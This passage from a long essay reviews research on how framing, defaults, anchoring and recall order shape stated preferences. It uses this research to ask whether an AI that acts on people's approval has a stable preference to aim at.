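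In one experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then were asked to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to pick the one that had been full. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either very impressive or very unimpressive and described its record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successes when the team was impressive. A manager who reads about 30 successes rather than 20 failures therefore has some reason to think well of the team and give it more money.

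This shows that wording can carry information, but not that the information causes the framing effect. Leong and colleagues (2017) tested that link with a basketball player who had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots":

1. One group judged how valuable the player was and gave higher ratings when the description said "made".
2. A second group estimated what a typical player achieves. Those who read "made" tended to assume that typical players score less often.
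3. Each member of a third group read one of these estimates, together with a full description of the player that gave both percentages. They rated the player more highly if their estimate came from somebody who had read "made".

The third group showed the effect without seeing a one-sided description, so the inference about typical players was enough to produce it. In a second experiment, the effect for the player was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew how often typical players score. The wording of the medical problem affected these people as much as everyone else, which suggests that they lacked a comparison there and weren't generally better at resisting frames.

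If this is the right explanation, attribute framing isn't evidence against a stable target. The person may value the treatment or the player consistently and give different answers because she received different evidence. A designer should then be able to reduce the effect by stating both percentages and what is typical.

In an experiment the wording is random, so a participant who infers the writer's opinion from it is being reasonable but is wrong. The answer worth tracking is presumably the one she would give if she knew the wording was random. Outside the laboratory, the wording usually does reflect the writer's opinion. When a company asks users to approve of an AI feature that "gets it right nine times out of ten", a favourable answer may partly be deference to the company, so using it as independent evidence that the feature is good would be circular.

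Leakage explains the disease problem much less well. The first version uses "saved" for both programmes, and the second uses "die" for both. People would have to infer something from the choice of wording that favours the certain programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. McKenzie and colleagues, who defend the leakage account of attribute framing, acknowledge that nobody has established this for risky choices.

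### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

David Mandel (2014) gives a different reason to doubt that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. He argues that people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", just as someone who says she has £20 on her may well have £25. On that reading, programme A saves 200 people or more, while programme B still saves 200 on average, so A is better. Similarly, "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, so programme C saves 200 people at most and D is better. The popular choices, A and D, would then both be sensible, because the two versions describe different outcomes.

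Mandel's remedy was to add the word "exactly". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, writing as Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his experiment before his paper appeared in print, and also reported results from classes taught by their colleague Uri Simonsohn:

| Experiment | Certain programme, lives saved | Certain programme, deaths | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
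| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

In Mandel's data, the word "exactly" halved the gap. But he had only about 38 people in each condition, and a reduction of this size could easily be due to chance (p = .293). Joe and Leif had about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Simonsohn's two classes, with 250 students in total, showed a gap as large as the one Mandel found with the original wording.

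Mandel also asked people how they understood the numbers. The usual effect appeared among those who read them as "at least" but not among those who read them as exact. This fits his account, but participants weren't assigned to a reading at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. McKenzie and colleagues add that the same switch occurs with gambles for money, where it is implausible that anyone reads a sure gain of a stated sum as a minimum. The "at least" reading may well influence some people's answers, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

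A related criticism has better support. The disease problem describes only part of the certain programme's outcome, but both possible outcomes of the gamble. When Kühberger (1995) completed the description to say that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-choice framing effects result partly from mismatched option descriptions*, also attribute part of the effect to this mismatch. Kühberger's full description may have removed an ambiguity about the other 400 people, or it may have brought the deaths into the version about saving, so that readers no longer saw only a gain. If the second explanation is right, the original effect still shows that a one-sided description can change people's judgments.

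To the extent that these critics are right, the two versions of the disease problem are different questions, and the results are not evidence against the fixed hypothesis. Someone who wants to know what people approve of can then describe each outcome in full. That is good practice even if the critics are wrong, but it helps only if people who read the full description give an answer they actually hold. They might instead be evenly divided or unable to decide.

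### Can both answers be right?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that it can be rational to value one thing differently under two descriptions, even when people know that the descriptions are equivalent in every relevant respect. In one of his examples from Greek tragedy, Agamemnon can see killing his daughter Iphigenia as obedience to the goddess Artemis or as the murder of his child, and he knows that both descriptions refer to the same act. Each description brings out a different reason, and Bermúdez holds that a rational person facing such a conflict should be able to consider both points of view and compare them. If the conflict remains unresolved, the person's judgment may reasonably depend on which description they have in mind.

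But Agamemnon's two descriptions aren't logically equivalent. Obeying a goddess doesn't generally entail murdering one's daughter, and each description leaves out something the other includes. "200 saved" and "400 dead" differ much less. Bermúdez applies his account to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but McKenzie and colleagues note that he doesn't use it to explain simple risky choices like the disease problem.

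They make a broader argument that does cover such choices. Description invariance is only a requirement of rationality, they say, if preferences are complete, and there is no good reason why a rational person must rank every pair of options. Suppose that someone cares about two features of an option and gives the first between two and three times as much weight as the second, but has no more exact weight in mind. The scores for three options are (5, 5), (4, 6) and (4, 7.5):

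| Option | Total if the first feature counts double | Total if it counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 15 | 20 |
| (4, 6) | 14 | 18 |
| (4, 7.5) | 15.5 | 19.5 |

By her values, (5, 5) is better than (4, 6) whichever weight she uses, but her values don't determine whether (5, 5) is better than (4, 7.5). She can therefore choose (5, 5) under one description and (4, 7.5) under another without going against her values. This example illustrates the partial hypothesis, which also implies that no description should lead her to choose (4, 6) over (5, 5).

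The disease problem might fall within such an open range. A person may want both to guarantee that some people survive and to give everybody a chance, without having decided which matters more. That would explain why the wording can influence her, but not why talk of saving favours the guarantee and talk of deaths favours the gamble. Explaining the direction of the effect still requires prospect theory or some other psychological account. The proposal would be easier to assess if experimenters improved one programme step by step and recorded when the wording stopped mattering. If the wording still changed her choice when one programme was clearly better by her own values, that would look much more like an error.

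Of the three defences, this one is the least helpful to a designer who wants a stable target. Better wording might reveal a single preference if wording carries information or if people misread the numbers. But if a person's values leave the question open, she has made no mistake, and better wording has no hidden answer to uncover. An AI that reported one of her answers as what she "really" approved of would be adding a judgement of its own. A defender of stable targets may therefore prefer to call framing effects errors, since an error implies a right answer. But many people who show the effect don't think they made an error, even after seeing both versions together.

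Nor does the defence mean that an AI can safely act on whichever answer it happens to get. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices about money. In the first, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most students (73%) made both of these popular choices, and only 3% made neither. Added together, the pairs look like this:

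- The popular pair gives a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760.
- The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750.

The unpopular pair is better by $10 in both the good case and the bad one. When another 86 students saw the pairs already added together, all of them chose the better pair. A different group made the choices separately for real money and showed a similar pattern.

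McKenzie and colleagues accept that answers which are harmless on their own can do harm in combination, though they doubt that people often face such finely balanced choices in real life. An AI that acts for someone over many months would have more chances to combine her answers than a participant in an experiment does. If it asked her to approve each step separately, it could follow every answer and still produce a result she would immediately reject if she saw it as a whole.

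## Do defaults record what people approve of, or produce it?

Wording and response methods influence people who answer a question, but a default also determines the outcome for people who never answer. A default is the option that applies unless a person acts, and the default effect is people's tendency to end up with an option more often because it is the default. In the earlier example of the meeting assistant, the feature is on by default and stays on until the user turns it off. The company will record a yes from users who like the feature, users who don't care, and users who have never opened the settings page.

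### Organ donation

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group had to imagine moving to a state where people are donors only if they sign up (opt-in), and another to a state where everybody is a donor unless they object (opt-out). Both groups could change their status with one click. A third group had to choose without a default.

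| Version | Agreed to be donors |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | 42% |
| Opt-out | 82% |
| No default | 79% |

*In the Literature* (2005), a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, calls this troubling because the form of the question seems to matter more than what people prefer. With about 54 people per group, sampling error could move the 40-point gap by some 17 points either way, but could not plausibly eliminate it.

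This experiment is more informative than most framing studies because it included a group without a default. That group's answers were close to those of the opt-out group, so one could conclude that most people approve of donating and that the opt-in default hides their approval. A 1993 Gallup poll supports this reading, since 85% of Americans said they approved of organ donation but only 28% had signed a donor card.

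However, a forced choice is also a way of eliciting preferences, and these participants were making an imaginary decision in which a generous answer committed them to nothing. When Virginia required residents to make the actual decision, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided, whereas a default would have recorded each of them as a yes or a no.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates across European countries. The rates ranged from 4% to 28% in four opt-in countries and from 86% to almost 100% in seven opt-out countries. But the opt-in rate is the share of people who signed up, while the opt-out rate is the share who did not object. Austria's 99.98% means that one person in 5,000 had registered an objection, and an Austrian who had never heard of the register counted as consenting. The rates are therefore very weak evidence about whether Austrians approve of donation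 more than Danes, whose rate was 4%.

Differences in actual donations are much smaller. After allowing for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, about 16%. Even this estimate comes from comparing countries that differ in many ways. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

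England switched to opt-out in May 2020, which allows a before-and-after comparison. According to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, which compares England with Spain, consent rates for deceased donation have not increased since the switch. Spain has a similar legal framework and far more donors (46.7 per million people in 2022), so something other than the default must explain its lead. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, caution that the English law's early impact is hard to judge because it took effect during the Covid-19 pandemic.

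Opt-out laws may also reduce donation by living people. Felder and Abbasi (2025), in *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations*, used data from 26 countries over 21 years and found that living people donate less when more organs from deceased donors are available. They attribute half of the higher rate of living donation in opt-in countries to the smaller supply of organs from deceased donors. If they are right, a drop in living donation offsets part of the increase in deceased donation that an opt-out law produces.

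One possible reason for the weak effect on donations is that families can infer little about a relative's wishes from silence. McLaughlin and Mays (2024), in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, explain that families in England are no longer supposed to make the decision, but that doctors still depend on them for medical and biographical information. An explicit yes may influence families more. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite New England figures from 2010 to 2012 showing that doctors recovered organs from suitable brain-dead patients 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered. People who register may also come from families that favour donation, so registration probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

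### Retirement saving

Pension defaults involve real money and last for years. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company that had begun to enrol new employees automatically in its 401(k), an American workplace retirement plan, unless they opted out. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports participation rates of 86% with automatic enrolment and 50% without it.

Besides enrolling employees in the plan, the default set how much they paid in and which fund held the money, and a large share of them left both settings alone. Very few of the employees hired earlier had picked that combination themselves. Madrian and Shea, quoted in Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011), add that in their simulations, people who stay with the default may have saved less in total after a few years than they would have in a plan that makes them decide.

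So the same form may record a preference on one point and produce an outcome on another. Most employees seem to want to join the plan eventually. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment was about 25% after one month, 55% after two and 80% after 20 months. For many of the people it enrolled, the default probably just brought forward a decision they would have made anyway. There is no similar evidence that employees wanted the default contribution rate or fund, which hardly anyone chose without being steered towards them.

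*Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined the longer-term effects of automatic enrolment and automatic yearly increases in contributions (auto-escalation) at nine firms that had introduced one or both. It compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. In the full estimate, these policies raise saving by 0.6% of income, compared with 2.6% when extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early studies did.

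The difference is not a measure of disapproval, because some of it arises when people change jobs before they are entitled to keep their employer's contributions, and some when departing employees withdraw 42% of their balances in cash, perhaps because they need the money. Two other causes are more informative about preferences. Employees who were not automatically enrolled raised their contributions on their own and closed much of the gap, and many employees refused the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, 43% accepted the increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

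Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, among customers of the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable to the employees in their own sample. If so, some of the Vanguard customers who accepted would have said no had they noticed. Employees who opt out have made a decision, but those who stay may approve of the increase, not mind it, or not have noticed it.

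The economist Taha Choukhmane offers an explanation that fits the fixed hypothesis. In his model, which Choi and colleagues summarise, workers know how much they want to save, but changing their contribution takes time and trouble equivalent to $250. New employees have little reason to take that trouble at once, partly because they lose the employer's contributions if they leave early. They therefore keep the default at first, whether it puts them in the plan or leaves them out, and those left out join later. In his data from 46 plans, automatic enrolment stopped increasing total contributions after the first year among workers who stayed with the firm, because those who had not been automatically enrolled had started to contribute more.

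This is good evidence that many workers have a savings goal that outlasts the default. It doesn't show that they had the goal when they were hired, since they could have formed it later while talking to colleagues or watching their pay rise. A cost of $250 also can't explain Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, where people could change their status with a click.

### How reliable is the default effect?

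*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets (73,675 participants) that compared an opt-in with an opt-out version. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies with a yes-or-no outcome, switching the default changed the share of people who took the option by about 27 percentage points.

The effect varied a lot across datasets. In 46 datasets people were significantly more likely to take the option when it was the default, in ten there was no significant difference, and in two they were significantly less likely to. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and worse for environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people may hold their environmental preferences more strongly, which would fit the partial hypothesis, but they did not measure how strongly anyone held a preference.

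A later dispute concerns "nudges", a wider group of interventions that change how options are presented without removing any. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, found an average effect of 0.45 (0.43 after a correction to the data) in more than 200 studies, and 0.62 for defaults. They also found signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, then averaged over several statistical models of this bias:

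| Estimate | All nudges | "Structure" nudges, including defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Corrected, all results | 0.04 | 0.12 (range 0 to 0.43) |
| Corrected, most precise result from each study | 0.11 | 0.23 (range 0 to 0.49) |

Almost no effect remains when all nudges are taken together. For the group that includes defaults, the ranges run from no effect to a substantial one, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. They did not analyse defaults separately.

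Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, reach similarly low averages with other methods but name defaults as an exception. They base that exception on the 2019 meta-analysis, so they don't confirm it independently. The meta-analysis checked for missing studies, using the same correction that cut the effect of framing on moral judgments by more than half. Here the correction instead added eight hypothetical studies with large effects and raised the average to 0.80. Such checks work poorly when effects vary this much, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution.

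The corrected averages depend on an assumption that may be wrong. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, and that the models assume true effects spread evenly around their mean. With a mean near zero, this implies many harmful nudges whose results nobody published. The data would look the same if most nudges did a little good and a few did a lot. When Replication Index analysed only the positive results with a method that drops the assumption, the average was 0.37, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60). That figure leaves out negative results, so it can't replace the overall average.

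A designer can reasonably worry about the default on a particular settings page even if the average effect is smaller than 0.68, and a small average wouldn't show that the users of that page had made up their minds.

### Why do people stay with a default?

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms, and each gives a different meaning to the fact that someone stayed:

| Mechanism | Why she stays | What staying shows |
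|---|---|---|
| Effort | Changing takes time or thought | She doesn't mind enough to act, or never considered it |
| Recommendation | She takes the default as advice | She trusts whoever set it |
| Reference point | Giving up the default feels like a loss | She favours it, at least partly because it was the default |

Suppose that v measures how much a person values an option and c is the cost of changing. If effort is all that matters, she leaves the default only when

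v(alternative) − v(default) > c.

From someone's staying with the default, an observer can therefore infer only that she doesn't think the alternative is better by more than c. She may love the default, be indifferent, or mildly dislike it. The larger c is, the less her staying shows. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. A Chilean who remained a donor after that change gave much weaker evidence of approval than one who had left the box blank. If a person never noticed the choice, an observer can't infer even this much, because she made no comparison.

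Johnson and Goldstein's design let people change the default with one click, which largely removed physical effort, and the default still had a large effect. But some people may have kept the default to avoid the difficulty of thinking about their own death.

Evidence that people treat defaults as recommendations comes from a study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had designed the choice. Effort alone wouldn't predict this, since opting out takes the same effort whether or not a person trusts the designer. Madrian and Shea likewise attribute part of the inertia in the company they studied to employees who regarded the default fund as investment advice. Such an employee may approve of following competent advice without having any view on the fund, so her approval should disappear if she learns that the default was arbitrary.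 The same problem arises with wording that carries information.

Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel tested the effect of the reference point more cleanly. They arbitrarily labelled one policy option the "status quo", and people found it more attractive. Favouring that option saved nobody any effort, although some participants may have assumed that the existing policy was there for a good reason. Of these mechanisms, the reference point is the hardest to reconcile with a stable target. Someone who keeps a default to save effort may still have a definite preference, and someone who treats it as advice may have a definite preference for good advice. But if the default changes what a person values, whoever chose it helped to create her approval, even though that approval is sincere.

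To compare the mechanisms across their 58 datasets, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how likely each design was to trigger each one. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but no larger where changing it took more effort. The status quo result weakened in one of their checks. The raters were also guessing at what went on in participants' minds, and few of the studies varied effort much, so the finding on effort is weak evidence about cases where opting out requires a notarised statement or pension paperwork.

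*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of nudges in general, reports that they work about as well when people are told about them, equally well on quick and careful decisions, and better when the person already wanted the option being encouraged. This suggests that nudges often help people do what they already had in mind, but it may not hold for every kind of default.

### Do people approve afterwards?

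The most direct evidence about an endorsement target would come from asking people whether they were content with the result of a default some time after it had applied to them. These studies offer very little such evidence. Jachimowicz and colleagues define the default effect as a difference in choices, and Choi and colleagues track contributions and withdrawals. A donor register can show who objected, but not who would be glad to be on it.

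Behaviour is an imperfect measure of approval. Workers who join a pension plan unprompted within two years presumably approve of joining it. Those who refuse an automatic increase presumably don't approve of the increase, or can't afford it. People who stay are harder to interpret. In Britain, the minimum default pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8% without a significant rise in opt-outs. That may reflect approval, but the employer's share also rose, from 1% to 3%, so leaving meant giving up more money each time, and a worker who resented the higher deduction could still sensibly stay.

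If everyone surveyed started with the same default, their satisfaction can't show whether the default recorded their preference or produced it, because the reference-point mechanism predicts that people will come to favour whatever they were given. A better test would assign people one of two defaults at random, wait a year, tell them the assignment had been random, and ask which option they wanted from then on. If both groups gave the same answers, the default would have delayed or obscured a preference without creating it. If each group still preferred the option it had started with, its approval would depend on the default even after reflection. A company that switches its meeting assistant on for everybody and surveys the remaining users a year later has tried only one of the two defaults, so its findings will be compatible with either outcome.

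## How is a preference put together at the moment of asking?

The experiments on response methods, wording and defaults compare people's answers. They show less about what a person does between hearing a question and answering it, and the three hypotheses disagree about that step. An AI still has a target if a person has settled values but takes shortcuts in applying them. It is less clear that it has one if the question determines which of her values she draws on.

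Psychologists and political scientists have several accounts of how people construct a preference when asked. We can compare these accounts using the example of a woman at a market stall who is deciding which of three mugs to buy and how much to pay.

### Trading accuracy for effort

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson proposed that people know several strategies for making decisions. They choose among them by weighing the effort that each strategy takes against how good a decision it is likely to produce. Suppose that the mugs cost the same, that the woman scores each feature out of ten, and that she cares most about looks:

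| Mug | Looks (weight 5) | Size (weight 3) | Sturdiness (weight 2) | Weighted total | Plain total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 9 | 3 | 4 | 62 | 16 |
| Green | 7 | 8 | 6 | 71 | 21 |
| White | 5 | 9 | 9 | 70 | 23 |

If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, she buys the green mug. If she adds up the scores without weighting them, she buys the white one, and if she just takes the best-looking mug, she buys the blue one.

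Payne, Bettman and Johnson measured effort by counting small mental steps, such as reading a score or adding two numbers. In the mug example, full weighing takes 26 steps: nine readings, nine multiplications, six additions and two comparisons. Adding without weights takes 17, and picking the best-looking mug takes five. Shortcuts become more attractive when there are more options or less time. In their computer simulations, rules that started with the most important feature could do better than full weighing under severe time pressure, because full weighing ran out of time.

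The form of the question also seems to affect how people go about answering it. Slovic describes a study by Schkade and Johnson (1989), who used a computer program to record how long people looked at the probabilities and the payoffs of bets. People who reversed their preferences spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing bets than when choosing between them. When people didn't reverse, there was little difference. This fits the idea that asking for a price draws attention to amounts of money, although it doesn't prove that looking longer at the payoffs caused the reversals.

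So far, this account fits the fixed hypothesis, but it takes the woman's weights as given. By those weights, the green mug is the right one, and a designer could help her find it by giving her more time or doing the sums for her. If looks had a weight of 4 instead of 5, though, the white mug would win by 65 to 64. Few people could say which of these weights is theirs, and someone with no exact weight in mind can't apply one accurately or inaccurately.

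### Reasons that crowd out other reasons

Query theory is about where such weights might come from. Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan presented it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain a well-known finding about mugs. Experimenters give some participants a mug and ask how much they would sell it for. Others don't get one, and say for what amount of cash they would rather have the money than the mug. Both groups end up with either a mug or money, yet the owners typically ask for at least twice as much. The usual explanation is that owners experience giving up the mug as a loss, and that losses weigh more than gains. Query theory explains it through memory:

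1. A person asked to value the mug puts questions to herself, such as why she would want the mug and why she would want the money.
2. She deals with these questions one after the other. An owner tends to start with reasons for keeping the mug, and someone without a mug tends to start with reasons for taking the money.
3. The reasons she has already recalled make it harder to recall reasons on the other side, so the question she starts with produces more of them.
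4. Her price reflects the balance of the reasons she has recalled.

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan first had people list their thoughts while valuing the mug. Owners and non-owners recalled different things in a different order, and these differences predicted their prices. The researchers then set the order themselves. When people listed their reasons in the order usual for their role, owners asked for more than non-owners, as in earlier studies. The gap disappeared when people listed them in the reverse order. Changing the order alone could also produce a similar gap among people who didn't own anything.

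The experiment with reversed order is the stronger evidence, because the thoughts people list spontaneously might only justify a price they already have in mind. It shows that the order of recall can change a price, but order may not be the whole reason owners normally ask for more, since people don't usually have to write out their reasons before they sell a mug.

Reversing the order brings the two groups' valuations of the mug together by making each group start with the reasons it would normally reach last, but it doesn't reveal the mug's true value. If a designer asked half of the users for reasons in favour first and the other half for reasons against, the order would no longer bias the average, but each user's answer would still depend on which half she was in.

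The same process may operate in policy judgments. David Hardisty, Johnson and Elke Weber (2010) had 898 Americans choose between otherwise identical products, one of which included a charge for its carbon emissions. Labeling the charge a "tax" or an "offset" changed the preferences of Republicans and independents but not of Democrats. Hardisty and colleagues attribute this to the order of people's thoughts, with the word "tax" leading some people but not others to think of objections first. Whether a label has any effect would then depend on the reasons a person already associates with it.

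### A sample of what comes to mind

The political scientist John Zaller developed a related account of answers to opinion polls, first with Stanley Feldman and then in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He uses the term "consideration" for any reason that might lead someone to take one side of an issue. He argues that most people have conflicting considerations on most political issues and no ready-made opinion as specific as the question. When an interviewer asks, people answer according to whatever considerations come to mind at that moment.

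Zaller's theory is about politics, but one can work out its consequences for the mug. Suppose that the woman has ten considerations about buying it for £8, six in favour and four against. Three of them come to mind, and she goes with the majority. If the three are a random sample, there are 120 possible sets, and 80 of them contain at least two reasons to buy. She therefore says yes with a probability of two thirds. A question can shift this by making sure that a particular reason is among the three:

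| What comes to mind | Chance of yes: 6 for, 4 against | Chance of yes: 9 for, 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 67% | 100% |
| A reason to buy, then two at random | 83% | 100% |
| A reason not to buy, then two at random | 42% | 100% |

In the left-hand column, reminding her that her cupboard is already full changes a probable yes to a probable no. In the right-hand column, the wording has no effect, because one reason against can't outweigh two in favour. The same way of answering can therefore produce a judgment that changes with the wording in one person and a stable one in another. If half of a group switched their answers, an experimenter couldn't conclude that the other half had used a different process.

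This is close to the partial hypothesis. In Zaller's account, the woman's unstable answers aren't non-attitudes, since she has reasons on both sides.

If the list of ten considerations were fixed and each counted equally, the account would suggest a possible endorsement target, the answer she would give if all ten came to mind. She would say yes, by six to four. Reflection would work like taking a larger sample, and longer reflection would bring her closer to that answer. But a conversation about the mug may remind her of an old consideration or give her a new one, and she may decide during it that one reason matters more than three others. The balance after reflection would then depend partly on the conversation.

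### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

These accounts predict that people's answers will shift with the question, so they also have to explain why people often seem consistent. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that this consistency can appear after an arbitrary first answer.

Researchers showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, a government-issued ID number. Someone whose number ended in 25 said yes or no to $25. The students then stated the most they would pay. Both the yes-or-no answer and the stated maximum could lead to an actual purchase, so the students had a reason to be truthful.

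These are the average prices of the students with the lowest and the highest digits, a fifth of the class each:

| Product | Lowest fifth of digits | Highest fifth of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

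The digits acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know how the products within a category ranked, but not how much any of them was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. At $60, she would refuse both. At $25, which falls within both ranges, small influences can decide her answer. Once she has agreed to buy the average wine for $25, she treats that answer as a precedent. She concludes that the rare wine must be worth more than $25, and her later prices will be consistent with this.

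A student might be unsure what to pay for a keyboard because she doesn't know how useful it will be. To rule out this kind of uncertainty, the researchers played people a sample of an unpleasant noise. They asked whether people would listen to it again for a certain sum, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept for sounds of different lengths. People who were first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60. The gap did not appear to shrink over nine rounds, even though people who accepted a randomly drawn payment heard the noise again and could learn how bad it was.

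In another experiment with 90 students, the sounds lasted up to ten minutes. Some students heard about the shortest sound first and others about the longest:

| Order of questions | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Each row looks sensible by itself, with higher prices for longer sounds, but the rows are almost $2 apart at every length. The two groups' first prices ($3.78 and $5.16) were fairly close, even though one group's first sound was six times as long as the other's. People then adjusted their later prices up or down from their first one.

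Auctions didn't remove the effect of the starting price. Groups of six to eight students competed to be paid for listening, with every bid shown on a board. Bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from $1 still asked for much more than groups that had started from 10 cents. A market can thus produce a consistent price without revealing what the participants wanted beforehand.

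After the long sounds in the noise experiments, the students ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. However, neither the anchor nor the order of the questions had a detectable effect on the ranking. Their dislike of the noise may therefore have been fairly stable, and the arbitrary part may have been its conversion into dollars.

### Do the results hold up?

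The experiment with the products was small and found a very large effect, and such effects often shrink in later studies. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) failed to reproduce the anchoring effect with unpleasant noise. However, Bergman and colleagues (2010) found a significant effect for five of six products in Sweden.

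In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) ran a preregistered experiment with 316 people. Each participant rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then named their lowest selling price. The fifth of participants who rolled the highest prices asked for €6.74 and the fifth who rolled the lowest asked for €6.29, a ratio of 1.07. In the original experiment, this ratio ranged from 2.16 to more than 3 across six products.

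For each extra euro on the dice, selling prices rose by about 2 cents, with a margin of error from −10 to +14 cents. The original prices for the average wine imply a rise of roughly 24 cents per dollar, assuming the students' digits were evenly spread. The comparison isn't exact because one group was buying and the other selling, but sampling error in the larger study is unlikely to explain the difference.

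Ioannidis and colleagues point out that wine is familiar and that participants who roll the dice themselves can see that the number means nothing. A social security number should be equally meaningless, but in two earlier experiments by Chapman and Johnson, 34% and 15% of participants said they considered it informative. Part of the original effect might therefore come from participants mistaking the number for information, which would threaten a stable target much less than an effect of pure chance would.

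Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tested this explanation among others and reached a more favourable conclusion. They varied whether the anchors came from social security numbers or a random number generator, and whether people took part in a class or a laboratory. Across 392 participants, they found strong anchoring, near the middle of earlier results, and these differences in procedure didn't explain why other studies had disagreed. They also found no sign that selective publication had created the effect. The effect did depend on whether the anchors fell among the prices people considered plausible. This fits the idea of a range, since nobody would be undecided about an offer of £500 for a mug.

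Anchoring is among the more robust findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between high and low anchors, and the effect remains large after correction for extensive publication bias. But in many anchoring studies, people are trying to find a correct answer, such as the length of a river. The meta-analysis also reports smaller or no effects when the anchors are random numbers or when people have an incentive to answer well. Both conditions applied to the students who priced keyboards.

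So arbitrary numbers probably do move stated prices in some settings, but we shouldn't expect them to triple the price of a keyboard. Even when dice don't move a price, the price may not be settled. The dice had no influence in the wine experiment, but after participants traded bottles in groups of two or eight, the prices within each group were closer together, apparently because the traders influenced one another. Some may have taken the offers as a hint about what the bottle cost in a shop, which nobody had told them.

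### Why orderly answers don't prove a prior preference

Economists usually check whether people respond sensibly to changes, for example by buying less of something when its price goes up. Passing this test doesn't show that people have stable preferences, even if we set aside the disputed anchoring results. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who noted in 1962 that people who chose at random among the things they could afford would pass it too.

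Suppose a man has £12 and buys a random number of mugs, with every affordable number equally likely. At £2 each, he buys between zero and six, or three on average. At £4, he buys between zero and three, or one and a half on average. His average purchases fall as the price rises, as in an ordinary demand curve, even though he has no preference about mugs.

A single person's choices can also be transitive because she remembers her past choices and wants to be consistent, even if her earlier preferences had little to do with them. Someone who remembers choosing tea over coffee and coffee over juice, and who cares about consistency, will choose tea over juice even if a coin flip decided the first two choices.

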